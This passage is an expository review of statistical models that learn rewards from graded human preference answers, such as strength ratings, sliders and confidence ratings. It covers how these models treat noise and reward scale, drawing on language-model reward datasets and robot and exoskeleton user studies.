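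The paper also tests whether strength ratings in HelpSteer3 predict a held-out annotator's choice when the remaining annotators agree on the better response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their average strength rating was 1.5 or less out of 3, and 100% of the time when it was 2.5 or more. The ratings clearly carry information about reliability, but the paper acknowledges that both kinds of cutpoint predict this pattern. A strong rating could mean a large gap or only a gap that is large relative to the noise.

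### Noise that depends on the annotator or the task

Estimating a separate noise scale for every pair would take many ratings per pair. We can use fewer ratings if we assume that the noise depends on a few things we can observe, such as the annotator's training or the subject of the question. Social scientists use this approach when they compare groups of people, and they developed it because ignoring differences in noise can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

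Williams (2010), in *Fitting heterogeneous choice models with oglm*, explains the problem with some simple cases. Suppose something affects answers twice as strongly in one group as in another, but that group's answers are also three times as noisy. An ordinary ordered logit assumes the same noise in both groups, so it estimates the effect in the first group as two-thirds of the effect in the second, and the stronger effect looks weaker. If the noise is only twice as large, the two effects look identical.

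Williams discusses a 1999 case of this kind, in which the sociologist Paul Allison compared the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Allison suggested that unmeasured factors might matter more for women and make their careers less predictable. A publication record, for example, could then appear to help women less even if its underlying effect was the same.

The remedy is called a heterogeneous choice model. It replaces the common noise scale with

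s = exp(γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

where each z is an observed feature and each γ is a weight estimated from the data. The exponential keeps the noise scale positive. For chatbot comparisons, z₁ might be 1 for novice annotators and 0 for experts. If no other feature is in play, experts have a noise scale of 1, and exp(γ₁) shows how much noisier novices are. The model pools all the comparisons made by novices, so nobody has to rate the same pair hundreds of times.

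This model assumes that everyone has the same cutpoints. If novices say "strongly" at half the felt difference that experts require, the model will overestimate both the novices' noise and the gaps they perceive by a factor of two. Pooling reduces the amount of data we need but still requires this assumption.

### Cutpoints with a known size

We can measure the absolute scale if we know where the cutpoints lie in some outside unit. Jackman's lecture notes, *Models for Ordered Outcomes* (2000), list the options for models with normally distributed noise. Researchers usually set the noise's standard deviation to 1 and one cutpoint to 0. If they know two cutpoints, they can estimate the standard deviation instead.

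Jackman's example comes from Krehbiel and Rivers's study of 1977 US Senate votes. Senators chose between minimum wages of $2.90 and $3.15 an hour, and then between $3.05 and $3.15. If each senator voted for the wage closer to their ideal, the cutpoints dividing the two sides were the midpoints, $3.025 and $3.10, which are in dollars and 7.5 cents apart. The estimated standard deviation of the noise was 10.5 cents, where "noise" means the variation in senators' ideal wages that the researchers' other variables did not explain.

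Another of Jackman's examples uses three votes on the 1981 defence budget, in which one of the alternatives was an unknown amount. The additional vote made it possible to estimate that amount as well, and the noise was about $6.2 billion.

For comparisons between two options, zero is already a known cutpoint, because it is where the annotator switches from B to A. Knowing one more cutpoint would be enough to determine the noise scale. If "strongly better" reliably meant "worth at least a dollar more", for example, ratings would give the noise scale in dollars. The labels in HelpSteer and Llama 2 don't refer to any such quantity, so their nonzero cutpoints have no known values.

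### Three answers to the same prompt

A developer could also decide in advance how much reward each label stands for. "Slightly better", "better" and "much better" might count as margins of 1, 2 and 3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* includes a theorem about when such margins determine the noise scale of a single prompt. It concerns the score

(Δ − m)/s

where m is the margin. This is the log-odds of "strongly better" with a known margin in place of the unknown cutpoint. The theorem assumes that we know the score of every comparison and that all comparisons for the prompt have the same noise scale.

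One comparison is not enough to separate noise from reward scale, because Δ and s are both unknown, but three comparisons among three answers can be enough. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the noise scale is 2. The reward gap is 2 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 4 between A and C. If the margins for these comparisons are 1, 1 and 3, all three scores are 0.5.

Someone who knows only the scores and margins can test any noise scale s, because each gap equals s times the score, plus the margin. A noise scale of 4 would make the gaps 3, 3 and 5, which is impossible because the gap between A and C has to be the sum of the other two. Only a noise scale of 2 makes the gaps add up.

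If the margin between A and C is 2 instead of 3, its score is 1. A noise scale of 4 now implies gaps of 3, 3 and 6, which add up. A noise scale of 1 implies gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which also add up, as do the gaps for every other noise scale. We can no longer use the margins to find the noise scale, because giving each answer a fixed bonus (2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C) would produce the same margins. A change in the rewards can then offset any change in the noise scale.

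Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that known margins determine the noise scale if and only if giving each answer a fixed bonus cannot reproduce all the margins. Such bonuses always exist for a single comparison of two answers, or for a chain of comparisons that never forms a loop. They do not exist when someone compares the same pair twice with different margins, and those two scores are enough to find the noise scale.

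Even when the condition holds, small errors in the scores can change the estimate a lot. In the triangle with margins of 1, 1 and 3, the noise scale is 1 divided by the sum of the A-over-B and B-over-C scores minus the A-over-C score. That divisor is 0.5, which gives a noise scale of 2. If each score is off by 0.1 and the errors add up, the divisor could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the estimated noise scale could be anywhere from 5 to 1.25. The estimate is even more sensitive when the margins almost cancel out.

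Real preference data rarely meet the condition. None of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data met it, because all but one had a single pair of answers and the remaining prompt had two pairs with no answer in common. In HelpSteer3, 644 of the 22,756 prompts had more than one pair, but only 12 met the condition. Eleven of those repeated the same pair of answers with different ratings, and one had a loop of comparisons. These counts exclude one faulty record in each dataset that compares an answer with itself.

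Because the theorem requires scores and a dataset records labels, we would need many ratings of the same pair to estimate each score, not just more triangles. The developer also chooses the margins. Doubling all of them while keeping the scores the same doubles the calculated noise scale, so the absolute unit comes from the margin the developer assigns to "slightly better".

The paper's training method therefore uses a neural network to predict a relative scale, kept between 0.5 and 2, from features of each prompt. The paper does not claim that this scale equals the annotators' noise. The scale may reflect unclear instructions or hard questions, but also errors in the output of the models used to estimate it. The paper also proves that, under simplified conditions, two prompts can get different scales simply because the answers to one vary more in length. Dividing by answer length removes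 that distortion.

### Why perfectly ordered ratings inflate the rewards

Most language-model training takes the simpler approach of setting the noise s to 1 for every comparison. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with an ordered logit model that learns the cutpoints and rewards together. Fixing the noise seems to settle the reward scale, because we can no longer multiply the noise, rewards and cutpoints by the same factor. But a different problem arises if the model fits the ratings too well.

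Suppose an annotator rates A "moderately better", the cutpoints for that label are 1 and 2, and the reward model gives a gap of 1.5. The gap falls in the right category, but with s = 1 the probability of that label is only 24%. If we multiply the gap and the cutpoints by ten and keep s = 1, the probability rises to 99%. Training therefore favors the larger values, because it rewards the model for assigning high probabilities to the labels that annotators gave.

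Multiplying Δ, c and s by the same factor changes nothing. With s fixed at 1, enlarging the rewards and cutpoints therefore has the same effect as shrinking the noise. If every gap in the training data falls in the right category, zero noise fits the data best, and a model with s = 1 can approach that fit only by increasing its rewards without limit. Training then has no finite solution, as Theorem 3.1 of the paper proves.

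Mistakes and disagreements in the ratings limit the reward scale, because the penalty for a gap that falls in the wrong category eventually grows in proportion to the scale. However, a large neural network can memorise many odd ratings, and training on HelpSteer's averaged scores leaves out how far the annotators disagreed about a pair. A reward model can therefore underestimate the noise in the annotators' ratings.

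The same thing happens with plain choices. Cattelan notes that a player who wins every match in a tournament gets an infinite strength in the Bradley–Terry model. Statisticians avoid this by adding a penalty for extreme estimates or a correction for bias.

Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the squared cutpoints. In their HelpSteer3 runs without it, the cutpoints kept growing throughout training, and the rewards of preferred and rejected answers kept moving apart. With the penalty, the cutpoints and rewards both stabilized. A penalty weight of 1 produced slightly smaller rewards than a weight of 0.1, and the best weight ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset. The penalty keeps the cutpoints small, and the rewards have to stay in proportion to them. The choice of penalty therefore helps set the final reward scale, so a reward gap of 3 in one trained model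 may not mean the same as a gap of 3 in another.

A model with s = 1 everywhere also cannot use the ratings to find out which comparisons are noisy. In the tax pair, 50% of ratings were "A strongly better" and 27% were "B strongly better". With s = 1 and the cutpoint still at 1, a gap of 1 would fit the first percentage and a gap of 0 would fit the second. The best compromise is a gap of about 0.7, which is below the true gap of 1. The strong ratings on both sides could have revealed the noise, but in this model they only lower the estimate.

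## What do robot studies with sliders show?

A robot that adapts to one person may get only 10 or 20 answers, so robotics researchers have tried to learn more from each one. In simulations and two small user studies, robots that learned from slider answers predicted people's later answers better than robots that learned from choices. The researchers fitted one noise level to a pilot study with three people and used it for everyone, so the robots did not estimate how noisy each person's slider answers were.

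### An "about equal" button

The simplest graded answer adds an "about equal" option to the choice between A and B. Bıyık and colleagues model this option with a minimum perceivable difference, a cutpoint c. With the noise scale set to 1, the probability of choosing A is σ(Δ − c), the probability of choosing B is σ(−Δ − c), and "about equal" has the remaining probability. This has the same form as the Rao–Kupper model of ties.

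The simulations used c = 1. At that setting, when two robot motions are equally good, the user answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each motion 27% of the time. With a reward gap of 3, the user picks the better motion 88% of the time, answers "about equal" 10% of the time and picks the worse motion 2% of the time. A forced choice would be wrong 5% of the time.

In the simulated tasks, the button consistently reduced wrong answers and the robot learned faster. The drop in wrong answers is expected, because the formula moves some of the hesitant answers to the button. To test whether the robot learned anything from the ties themselves, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations and discarded the ties. Keeping them helped in three of the four tasks and made little difference in the fourth.

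In another test, the robot estimated the cutpoint c along with the rewards for 100 simulated users, each with a different c between 0 and 2. It did worse than a robot that knew c, but better than one that used forced choices.

Nobody measured c for real people. In the user studies, 15 people judging simulated robots and 12 judging a real one compared options only by forced choice. They also rated how easy each question was and said whether they could tell the options apart, but the researchers used these answers to compare ways of picking questions, not to estimate noise.

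The assumed noise also affects which questions the robot asks. Bıyık and colleagues score a possible question by its information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would still have if their rewards were known. A question about 4.9 versus 5.1 metres per second scores badly because the person would be nearly as unsure as the robot. A robot that underestimates the noise will overestimate how useful such questions are.

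### From reward gap to slider position

Wilde and colleagues replace the three answers with a slider that runs from −1 to 1. Their model starts with an ideal user, who pushes the slider all the way to one end when the reward gap is at least c. For a smaller gap Δ, the user moves the slider to Δ/c. If c is 5, a gap of 2 puts the slider at 0.4, and a gap of 8 puts it at 1.

Real users are less exact, so the model adds a random error from a bell curve to the intended position, then rounds the result to the nearest slider step. With steps of 0.1, an intended position of 0.4 and an error of +0.17 give an answer of 0.6.

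A position between the ends is more informative than a choice because it gives an equation. Suppose a robot carries drinks across a kitchen, and a route's reward is a weighted sum of its speed and its distance from a hot pan. Route A is one unit faster than B but one unit closer to the pan, so the reward gap is the speed weight minus the distance weight. If the user chooses A, the robot learns only that speed matters more than distance. If an ideal user puts the slider at 0.4, the robot learns that

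speed weight − distance weight = 0.4c

Suppose a second pair differs only in speed, again by one unit, and the user puts the slider at 0.8. The speed weight is then 0.8c and the distance weight is 0.4c, so speed matters twice as much as distance. Two choices without the slider would have shown only that the user likes speed and cares about it more than distance.

A slider at the end gives an inequality, but a stronger one than a choice does, because it shows that the gap is at least c rather than just above zero. Wilde and colleagues prove that, without noise, the worst-case error after a given set of questions is never larger with slider answers than with choices. With noise, each equation becomes a range of likely values, and the advantage depends on how wide that range is.

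In the paper, c is the largest reward gap between any two available routes multiplied by a saturation level between 0 and 1. A c of 5 could come from a largest gap of 10 and a saturation of 0.5, or from a largest gap of 5 and a saturation of 1. The slider position depends only on the product. The robot can still learn the saturation level, because any candidate set of weights implies a largest gap, and dividing c by that gap gives the saturation. As with strength ratings, the absolute reward scale remains unknown.

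The robot learns the weights and the saturation level, but the researchers fix the size of the slider error in advance. An error of 0.35 on the slider corresponds to 0.35c in reward units, so they are fixing the ratio of noise to cutpoint, which strength ratings can reveal.

The slider model also differs from the ordered logit model when the gap is very large. In the ordered logit, someone with an overwhelming preference almost always picks the top label. The slider model adds the error after the ideal position has reached its limit of 1, so with an error of 0.35 and steps of 0.1, the same person reaches the end of the slider only 56% of the time.

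### Simulated drivers

The main simulation used a driving task in which ten features, such as speed, smoothness and distance from another car, determined the reward. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 sets of preference weights and paired each set with four saturation levels (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which made 284 simulated users. Each user answered 20 questions with a slider error of 0.1.

The researchers measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. It is 1 when the two sets of weights are in the same proportions and about 0 when they are unrelated. When the robot picked questions by information gain, alignment reached 0.77 with choices that allowed "about equal" and 0.86 with sliders. (A table in the appendix gives 0.79 and 0.90.) With random questions, alignment was 0.64 with choices and 0.75 with sliders. Alignment ignores the overall size of the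 weights, so it doesn't show whether the robot recovered the reward scale.

Sliders made less difference to the robot's driving, since rough weights are often enough to find a very good route. With information gain, the best route under the learned weights earned 97% of the achievable reward after 20 choices, and sliders raised this to 100%.

The simulated choices may have been an easy baseline to beat. To keep the noise model the same, the researchers simulated a choice as a slider with a step of 1, so every position between −0.5 and 0.5 became "about equal". A user with a saturation level of 1 would then typically call two routes equal whenever the gap was less than half the largest gap available. Real people would probably choose "about equal" less often. However, forced choices did slightly worse still, and on an easier driving task the researchers' version of "about equal" did better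 than the one in the 2019 paper.

### Serving a drink

In the user studies, people trained a Fetch robot, which has one arm and a wheeled base, to bring a customer a drink. Participants watched videos of the robot online and compared routes that differed in the drink, the speed, the height of the arm and how the robot dealt with a pan in its way. Before starting, they wrote down their preference for each factor, which the researchers hoped would make their answers more consistent.

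The first study had 18 participants and the second had 14. Each person answered 10 questions per condition and another 10 random slider questions, which the researchers held back to test the robot's predictions. The sets of questions came in random order. Participants also watched the best route under each set of learned weights and rated how well it matched their preferences.

| Study | Answer format | How the robot picked questions | Log-likelihood of 10 held-out slider answers | Fit of the learned route (1–5) |
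|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Choice with "about equal" | At random | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| First | Slider | At random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First | Slider | By information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| Second | Choice with "about equal" | By information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| Second | Slider | By information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the robot assigned to the held-out answers, so a number closer to zero means better predictions. Sliders led to better predictions than choices in both studies (p < 0.001). But people didn't rate the routes learned from sliders significantly better than those learned from choices. In the first study, with random questions, they rated the slider routes slightly worse.

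Participants also found sliders harder to use. In the first study, they rated sliders 3.8 and choices 4.5 for ease on a five-point scale. In the second, the ratings were 3.6 for sliders and 4.6 for choices. Participants did not find sliders significantly more expressive, though expressiveness was the main reason for offering them.

Wilde and colleagues suggest the task was too easy to show a difference between the routes. Average ratings were already around 4 out of 5, so 10 questions of either kind may be enough to find a route people like. That fits the simulation, where choices led to near-optimal driving. Sliders might help more when a robot has to predict how someone would compare two mediocre routes.

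### Were the sliders tested on their own ground?

The held-out answers in the main analysis all came from sliders, which may have favoured the robots trained on sliders. Those robots could learn each person's saturation level. Someone who pushes the slider to the end for small gaps will do the same in the test, and a robot can predict this without a better estimate of the reward weights.

The researchers addressed this concern in an appendix, using data from the first study. They trained each robot on only seven answers and tested it on three slider answers and three choices. Sliders still did better (p < 0.05), whether the robot had picked the questions by information gain or at random. This makes it less likely that the advantage comes only from the test format, but a test on choices alone would have been cleaner, since half of the test answers still came from sliders.

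It is also unclear from the scores how good the predictions were. A slider with steps of 0.1 has 21 positions. If the scores are natural logarithms of the probabilities of those positions, giving every position equal probability would score −30.4 over ten answers. The best robots scored −29.7 and −28.8, which is barely better. This is partly because the assumed error of 0.35 makes exact positions hard to predict. Even a robot given each person's intended position would average only about −27 over ten answers near the middle of the slider, although it would do better near the ends.

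The robots that trained on choices scored far below −30.4, so they must have given low probabilities to many of the positions that people chose. The simulations didn't predict this. When Wilde and colleagues raised the simulated slider error to 0.3, sliders still improved alignment, but the log-likelihoods of the two formats were almost the same. Real users evidently differed from the simulated ones in some way that hurt the robots trained on choices, perhaps in how they used the "about equal" button or the slider.

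### How noisy are slider answers?

The assumed error of 0.35 came from a pilot study in which three people each answered 20 slider questions and 10 choice questions. The researchers trained the robot on 10 answers of each kind, tried errors from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and kept the value that best predicted the remaining 10 slider answers. They then used that value for all 32 participants in the main studies.

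An error of 0.35 is much larger than the 0.1 in the main simulation. Suppose someone slightly prefers A and means to put the slider at 0.2. An error of 0.1 would put the slider on B's side about 2% of the time, compared with 28% for an error of 0.35. The main gains in alignment therefore come from simulated users who were far more precise than the people in the pilot seemed to be.

But the 0.35 may not all be random error. Someone who always pushes the slider to one end might give the same answer every time, but the model predicts intermediate positions and counts the difference as noise. A person who cares about something not included in the robot's features would also look noisy. Wilde and colleagues suspect that the high value means their model is inaccurate, and they propose learning the error during the interaction.

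Asking the same question twice would help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who consistently uses the ends of the slider would repeat their answer, while someone with a shaky hand or an uncertain preference often would not. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback in Preference-Based Robot Learning* (2025) describes a study close to this design. Each participant answered the same 25 questions about a robot's navigation three times, once in virtual reality and twice on flat displays with different views. Because the display changed each time, differences between the answers would reflect both noise in the person's answers and the effect of the display.

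Using one value for everyone also gives some people's answers too little weight and other people's too much. The pilot procedure could in principle produce a separate value for each person, but an estimate based on 10 test answers would be very imprecise.

### Rating exoskeleton settings

Researchers also combine choices with grades in studies of exoskeletons, robotic frames that people wear to help them move. People in these studies usually rate each setting as they try it, instead of rating the difference between two. In *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), three people each walked in a lower-body exoskeleton for 40 trials. After each trial, they rated the gait as "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and they could also say whether they preferred it to the previous one.

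A rating with four labels can carry up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice. More labels would carry more information, but Li and colleagues worried that they would be harder to use and so less reliable. With four labels, most predicted ratings in the final ten trials were within one category of the person's actual rating.

The researchers fixed the model's cutpoints between labels and its separate noise scales for ratings and choices in advance. In their simulations, the noise ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 for ratings and from 0.02 to 0.06 for choices. They expected ratings to be noisier because a consistent rating requires people to remember all the gaits they have tried, whereas a choice involves only the last two.

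Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) built the same assumption into *POLAR*, a software toolbox for tuning robots. They also note that the right noise setting for choices depends on the range of the reward function.

The ratio of the two noise scales doesn't depend on that range, and we can estimate it with the model. Suppose someone rates gait A "good" 62% of the time and gait B 38% of the time. The log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5, and their difference, 1, is the reward gap divided by the rating noise. The cutpoint for "good" cancels out because it's the same for both gaits. If the person chooses A over B 88% of the time, the gap divided by the choice noise is 2. This person's ratings are then twice as noisy as their choices.

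Such an estimate requires many more answers than 40 trials provide, and it fails if the person's idea of "good" shifts during the session. Li and colleagues say that estimating the noise and cutpoints during learning is possible but could take a lot of computation. They found their three participants' ratings very noisy and proposed a separate study to measure the noise.

The more recent *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) collected enough answers to make a real attempt at this. It tested ankle and elbow exoskeletons on nine adults. In the ankle study, six people each tried 101 settings at three walking speeds. They rated every setting "unacceptable", "ambiguous" or "acceptable" and compared it with the previous one, with ties allowed, making 300 comparisons per person.

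The model nevertheless uses the same noise (0.20) and the same cutpoint for a tie (0.15) for everyone. These numbers are meaningful only because the model also assumes that rewards typically vary by about 1 across settings. With these values, two equally good settings would tie 55% of the time. The model also turns differences between ratings into extra comparisons with the same noise, but gives them less weight than direct choices.

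Baek and colleagues also discarded some of the best evidence about noise. If someone preferred the setting they had rated lower, the researchers asked them to repeat the latest rating and the comparison until the two agreed, and kept only the final answers. This makes sense for finding a comfortable setting, but an analyst would use the contradictions to measure how noisy a person's answers are. Without them, people will look more consistent than they were.

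### Measured noise and assumed noise

At least one robot study did estimate rationality from people's answers. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked a few people to compare ways of driving a car. They first estimated each person's rewards, then found the rationality parameter β that best explained the choices. The average β was 1.6 when people only made choices and 5.65 when they also said which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, mattered most. The noise scale was therefore about 3.5 times as large without the extra question.

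This may be because people think more carefully when they have to explain a choice, and most participants believed that the extra question had helped them. It may also be because the algorithm picked different pairs in the two conditions. Before a feature question, it tended to select pairs that differed in only a few ways, which are probably easier to judge. In either case, a noise level measured with one kind of question may be wrong for another, even for the same person.

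More recent robot studies vary widely in the questions they use and in how they treat noise. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) uses plain choices between two settings. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gave five volunteers an "equal" key but told them to avoid it. The screen also showed a score for each motion. Volunteers could have used these scores to decide close pairs, which would have made their choices on those pairs look more consistent than their own preferences alone would.

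Other studies simply assume a noise level. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method on simulated people with a β of 1 or 0.5, who also make outright mistakes 10% or 20% of the time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot sets a separate β for every feature in every question, and uses 0 for any feature it predicts the person will ignore. The robot sets these values before it asks the question, so they are based on its prediction of what the person will notice and not on the person's answers.

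In *CRED* (2026), participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose between the robot's routes. The researchers used these ratings to evaluate their way of picking questions, much as Bıyık and colleagues had done seven years earlier. A learner could instead use such ratings to decide how much to trust each choice.

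## Can a confidence rating set the noise level of a comparison?

A learner can use confidence ratings to weight each choice, and people's hesitant answers are on average less consistent than their confident ones. But people also hesitate when two options are almost equally good, so a learner that treats all hesitation as noise will mistake close options for unreliable answers. If people are overconfident, the learner may give a wrong answer so much weight that later answers can't correct it.

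### Five ratings, five noise levels

Zhang and colleagues use the ratings directly in a system that personalises an Xbox controller's vibrations. Each vibration lasts three seconds and has four adjustable properties: strength, the balance between the controller's two motors, pulse rate, and the share of each pulse cycle during which the motors run. In each of 40 rounds, a person feels two vibrations, picks one and rates their confidence from 1 to 5.

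The system estimates a reward for every combination of settings. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar rewards and every estimate comes with a measure of its uncertainty. The probability of choosing A is

Φ(Δ/u)

where u is the noise level for the person's confidence rating, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Statisticians call this a probit model. It behaves much like the Bradley–Terry model, and a noise level of 1.7 here corresponds roughly to s = 1 there.

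| Confidence rating | Noise level u | Rough equivalent in s | Chance of choosing the better vibration if the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("very unsure") | 9.0 | 5.3 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 5 ("very sure") | 0.01 | 0.006 | Nearly 100% |

The percentages leave out a small baseline noise, which the model adds to every comparison to cover things like irregularities in the motors.

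Suppose someone prefers A by 1 but picks B by mistake. With a confidence rating of 1, the model gives this mistake a probability of 46%, so it barely affects the estimates. With a rating of 4, the probability is 6%. With a rating of 5 ("very sure"), it is so close to zero that the choice acts almost as a hard constraint, and the learner has to adjust its other estimates until B comes out ahead. This happens even if the true gap is only 0.05, because the model still gives the mistake a probability of less than one in three million.

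The baseline noise softens the constraint, and a larger baseline softens it more, but the paper describes the baseline only as small. At a gap of 1, the probability of a "very sure" mistake is still about one in a trillion with a baseline of 0.1, but it is 8% with a baseline of 0.5, and a few contrary answers could then overrule the mistake.

Even rare mistakes of this kind can matter. Someone who is right 95% of the time when "very sure" and gives that rating 20 times in a session has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake. Reproducing 95% accuracy at a gap of 1 requires a noise level of about 0.6, close to what the map assigns to a rating of 4.

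### Thirteen people with a controller

Zhang and colleagues set the five noise levels from pilot studies and simulations, then used the same levels for all 13 participants in the main study. They acknowledge that a single mapping may not suit everyone, because people may use the confidence scale differently or change how they use it over time.

After the 40 rounds, each person judged four more pairs. The first compared the vibration that had the highest estimated reward to the worst of six others, and the second compared it to a middling one. The third contained two very different vibrations with a large gap in estimated reward. The fourth repeated the second with the positions swapped. The model predicted 92.3% of the choices (48 out of 52), and participants' average confidence in them was 4.38 out of 5.

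These pairs were fairly easy, since the system picked them for their differences in estimated reward. In a harder second test, participants adjusted the four properties by hand to make their ideal vibration, which the model ranked above only 81% of all possible settings on average. Participants still rated their satisfaction with the vibration the system recommended at 6.5 out of 7, and the 40 rounds took them only about 13 minutes.

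The study shows that the whole system can learn what people like, but not whether the confidence ratings helped, because all 13 participants gave them in every round. A first check would be to refit the model to the same answers with one noise level for every comparison and see whether it predicts the final choices less well. A full test would also need separate sessions without ratings, because the estimated rewards determine which pairs a person sees next.

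Participants gave their lowest questionnaire score, 5.6 out of 7, to the statement that the confidence rating helped them make decisions, and their answers to it also varied the most. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the ratings affect the final recommendation in a way participants can't see.

### A predecessor that reads hesitation as closeness

The controller system builds on uncertainty-unified preference learning (UUPL), which Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) developed for robots in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*. People choose between two options and say whether they are "very confident", "confident", "uncertain" or "very uncertain". A probit formula then uses a different noise level for each label.

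In the main example, a robot has to carry coffee across a cluttered table. One route risks a spill on Alice's keyboard and the other a spill on her headphones. She values both items, so she hesitates and weakly prefers the headphone route. A robot that ignores her hesitation might infer that passing over headphones is fine, when she would prefer a route that avoids both items.

Alice hesitates because the reward gap is small, and nothing in the story suggests that she would choose differently tomorrow. Peng and colleagues state that the four labels reflect how similar the options seem, with "very confident" indicating a strong preference. So UUPL's "confidence" ratings measure preference strength, and UUPL uses the noise level to make the estimated gap the right size.

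This works because the learner initially assumes that rewards are close to zero, and each choice pushes its estimates of the two rewards apart, but less so when the choice is noisier. Peng and colleagues calculate the estimated gap after a single comparison for a range of noise levels. They then pick four levels, which give the largest possible gap, two-thirds of it, one-third of it, and a gap of only 0.001.

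At very low noise the relationship reverses, because even a tiny gap is enough to explain the choice. UUPL avoids this by using only the range in which more noise means a smaller gap, but the controller system's lowest noise level appears to fall outside that range. Suppose the two vibrations are unrelated, their rewards have a starting standard deviation of 1, and there is no baseline noise. After one choice, the most probable gap rises from 0.17 for a confidence rating of 1 to 0.43, 0.67 and 0.74 for ratings of 2, 3 and 4, then drops to 0.04 for a rating of 5, the firmest preference.

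A baseline noise of 0.1 would raise that last figure to 0.34, still below the estimate for a rating of 2. Averaging over all plausible gaps, instead of taking the most probable one, would give 1.1 and restore the order. In a full session, other comparisons also push the rewards apart, so it is hard to say how much this affected the 13 participants.

### Learning what a user means by "uncertain"

UUPL calibrates noise levels for each user. The user sees pairs of options with made-up reward values, imagines that the values are their own, and says how confident they would be in choosing between the options. The system averages the reward gap for each confidence label and uses that average to set the label's noise level. A user who says "uncertain" at fairly large gaps gets a lower noise level for that label than one who uses it only for near-ties.

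This step measures how people translate reward gaps into words, so it estimates something like their cutpoints. It does not measure how often they choose inconsistently, because users never face the same choice twice. Imagined rewards may also be easier to judge than real ones, because a user who reads "7 versus 5" on a screen knows the gap exactly, while someone comparing two vibrations has to judge it by feel.

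Peng and colleagues tested UUPL in three simulated tasks, each repeated six times, against three earlier methods that learned only from choices. They measured the correlation between learned and true rewards, which is 1 when the two match perfectly apart from scale.

| Simulated task | Comparisons | Correlation with the true reward, choice-only methods | Correlation with the true reward, UUPL |
|---|---|---|---|
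| Preferred room temperature | 50 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Importance of objects on a table | 50 | 0.28 to 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Driving | 100 | 0.40 to 0.73 | 0.88 |

The simulated users' confidence came from the true reward gap, so UUPL had information about the size of each gap, which the other methods lacked. The results show how useful this information can be when it is accurate. Peng and colleagues also report that UUPL had the highest prediction accuracy and user ratings in their experiments and user studies.

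### Closeness counted as unreliability

Zhang and colleagues likewise tested their system on a simulated user whose confidence depended on the gap, but their formula doesn't model this dependence. It takes the rating as given when predicting the choice, so the rating affects how much the choice counts but provides no direct evidence about the gap. The learner can infer from a "very sure" answer that the gap is above zero, but not whether it is large.

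The mismatch matters most when there is plenty of data. Suppose a person's choices all have the same noise, with a standard deviation of 1. They prefer A to B by 0.2 and C to D by 2, so they choose A 58% of the time and C 98% of the time. They always rate their confidence 2 for the first pair, because A and B are so close, and 5 for the second.

A learner that used one noise level for both pairs would recover the gaps correctly. A learner that uses the controller system's map multiplies the first gap by 3.35 and the second by 0.01, so after enough answers it will estimate a gap of 0.67 between A and B and 0.02 between C and D. A baseline noise of 0.1 would raise the second estimate to about 0.28. These errors arise because the person's confidence already reflected the size of the gap, and the map corrects for it a second time.

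A high noise level therefore keeps the estimated gap small after one hesitant answer, as UUPL is designed to do. But it makes the estimate too large after hundreds of hesitant answers to the same question, because only a large gap could produce a 58% majority with that much noise. The 40 rounds with the controller are closer to the single-answer case because they seldom repeat a pair.

The map also gives very little weight to close comparisons. When two options have nearly equal reward, the information in a choice is proportional to 1/u². A learner using the controller system's map would therefore need 186 "very unsure" answers to learn as much about a small gap as from one answer rated 4. If the person hesitated only because the options were close, both kinds of answer should get equal weight.

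*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that close comparisons are worth keeping because learners need them to recover a person's preferences exactly, even though they are probably the hardest decisions to make. Someone who always takes the faster of two routes when it saves ten minutes, and never when it saves one, has a tipping point somewhere in between. Only choices near that point can locate it. Bıyık and colleagues recommended that robots ask easy questions, and the 2021 paper treats the choice of questions as a trade-off between ease for the person and information for the learner.

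### Predicting the choice and the rating together

One reply to the objection is to predict both answers with a model like the one for strength ratings, in which people say "sure" when the felt difference passes a cutpoint in either direction. With a cutpoint of 1 and a noise of 1, they will say "sure" 33% of the time for a gap of 0.2 and 84% for a gap of 2. Because the model predicts more hesitation over close pairs, it can explain both pairs with the same noise.

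As with the tax answers, many high ratings on both sides then indicate more noise. If people choose A over B 58% of the time but say "sure" in 60% of their answers, the best fit has a noise of about 1.9 and a gap of about 0.4. Under the controller system's map, those confident answers would instead count as the most reliable.

A confidence rating can set the noise level only if people say "sure" when the difference they feel reaches a fixed size, rather than a multiple of their own noise. A joint model therefore removes the double correction but still needs an assumption about what "sure" means.

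Survey researchers have tried several ways of using confidence ratings. In a stated choice survey, respondents choose between hypothetical options, such as flood protection plans with different costs, and may then say how certain they are. Analysts used to recode or delete uncertain answers. In a survey on environmental values, Lundhede, Olsen and colleagues (2009) instead modelled stated certainty explicitly. They found this more appealing in principle, but it did little to improve the model's performance.

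Models of this kind estimate the noise at each level of certainty from the survey choices, so nobody has to fix the mapping from certainty to noise in advance. They also estimate the reward gap from the features of each option, which helps to distinguish a close comparison from a noisy one.

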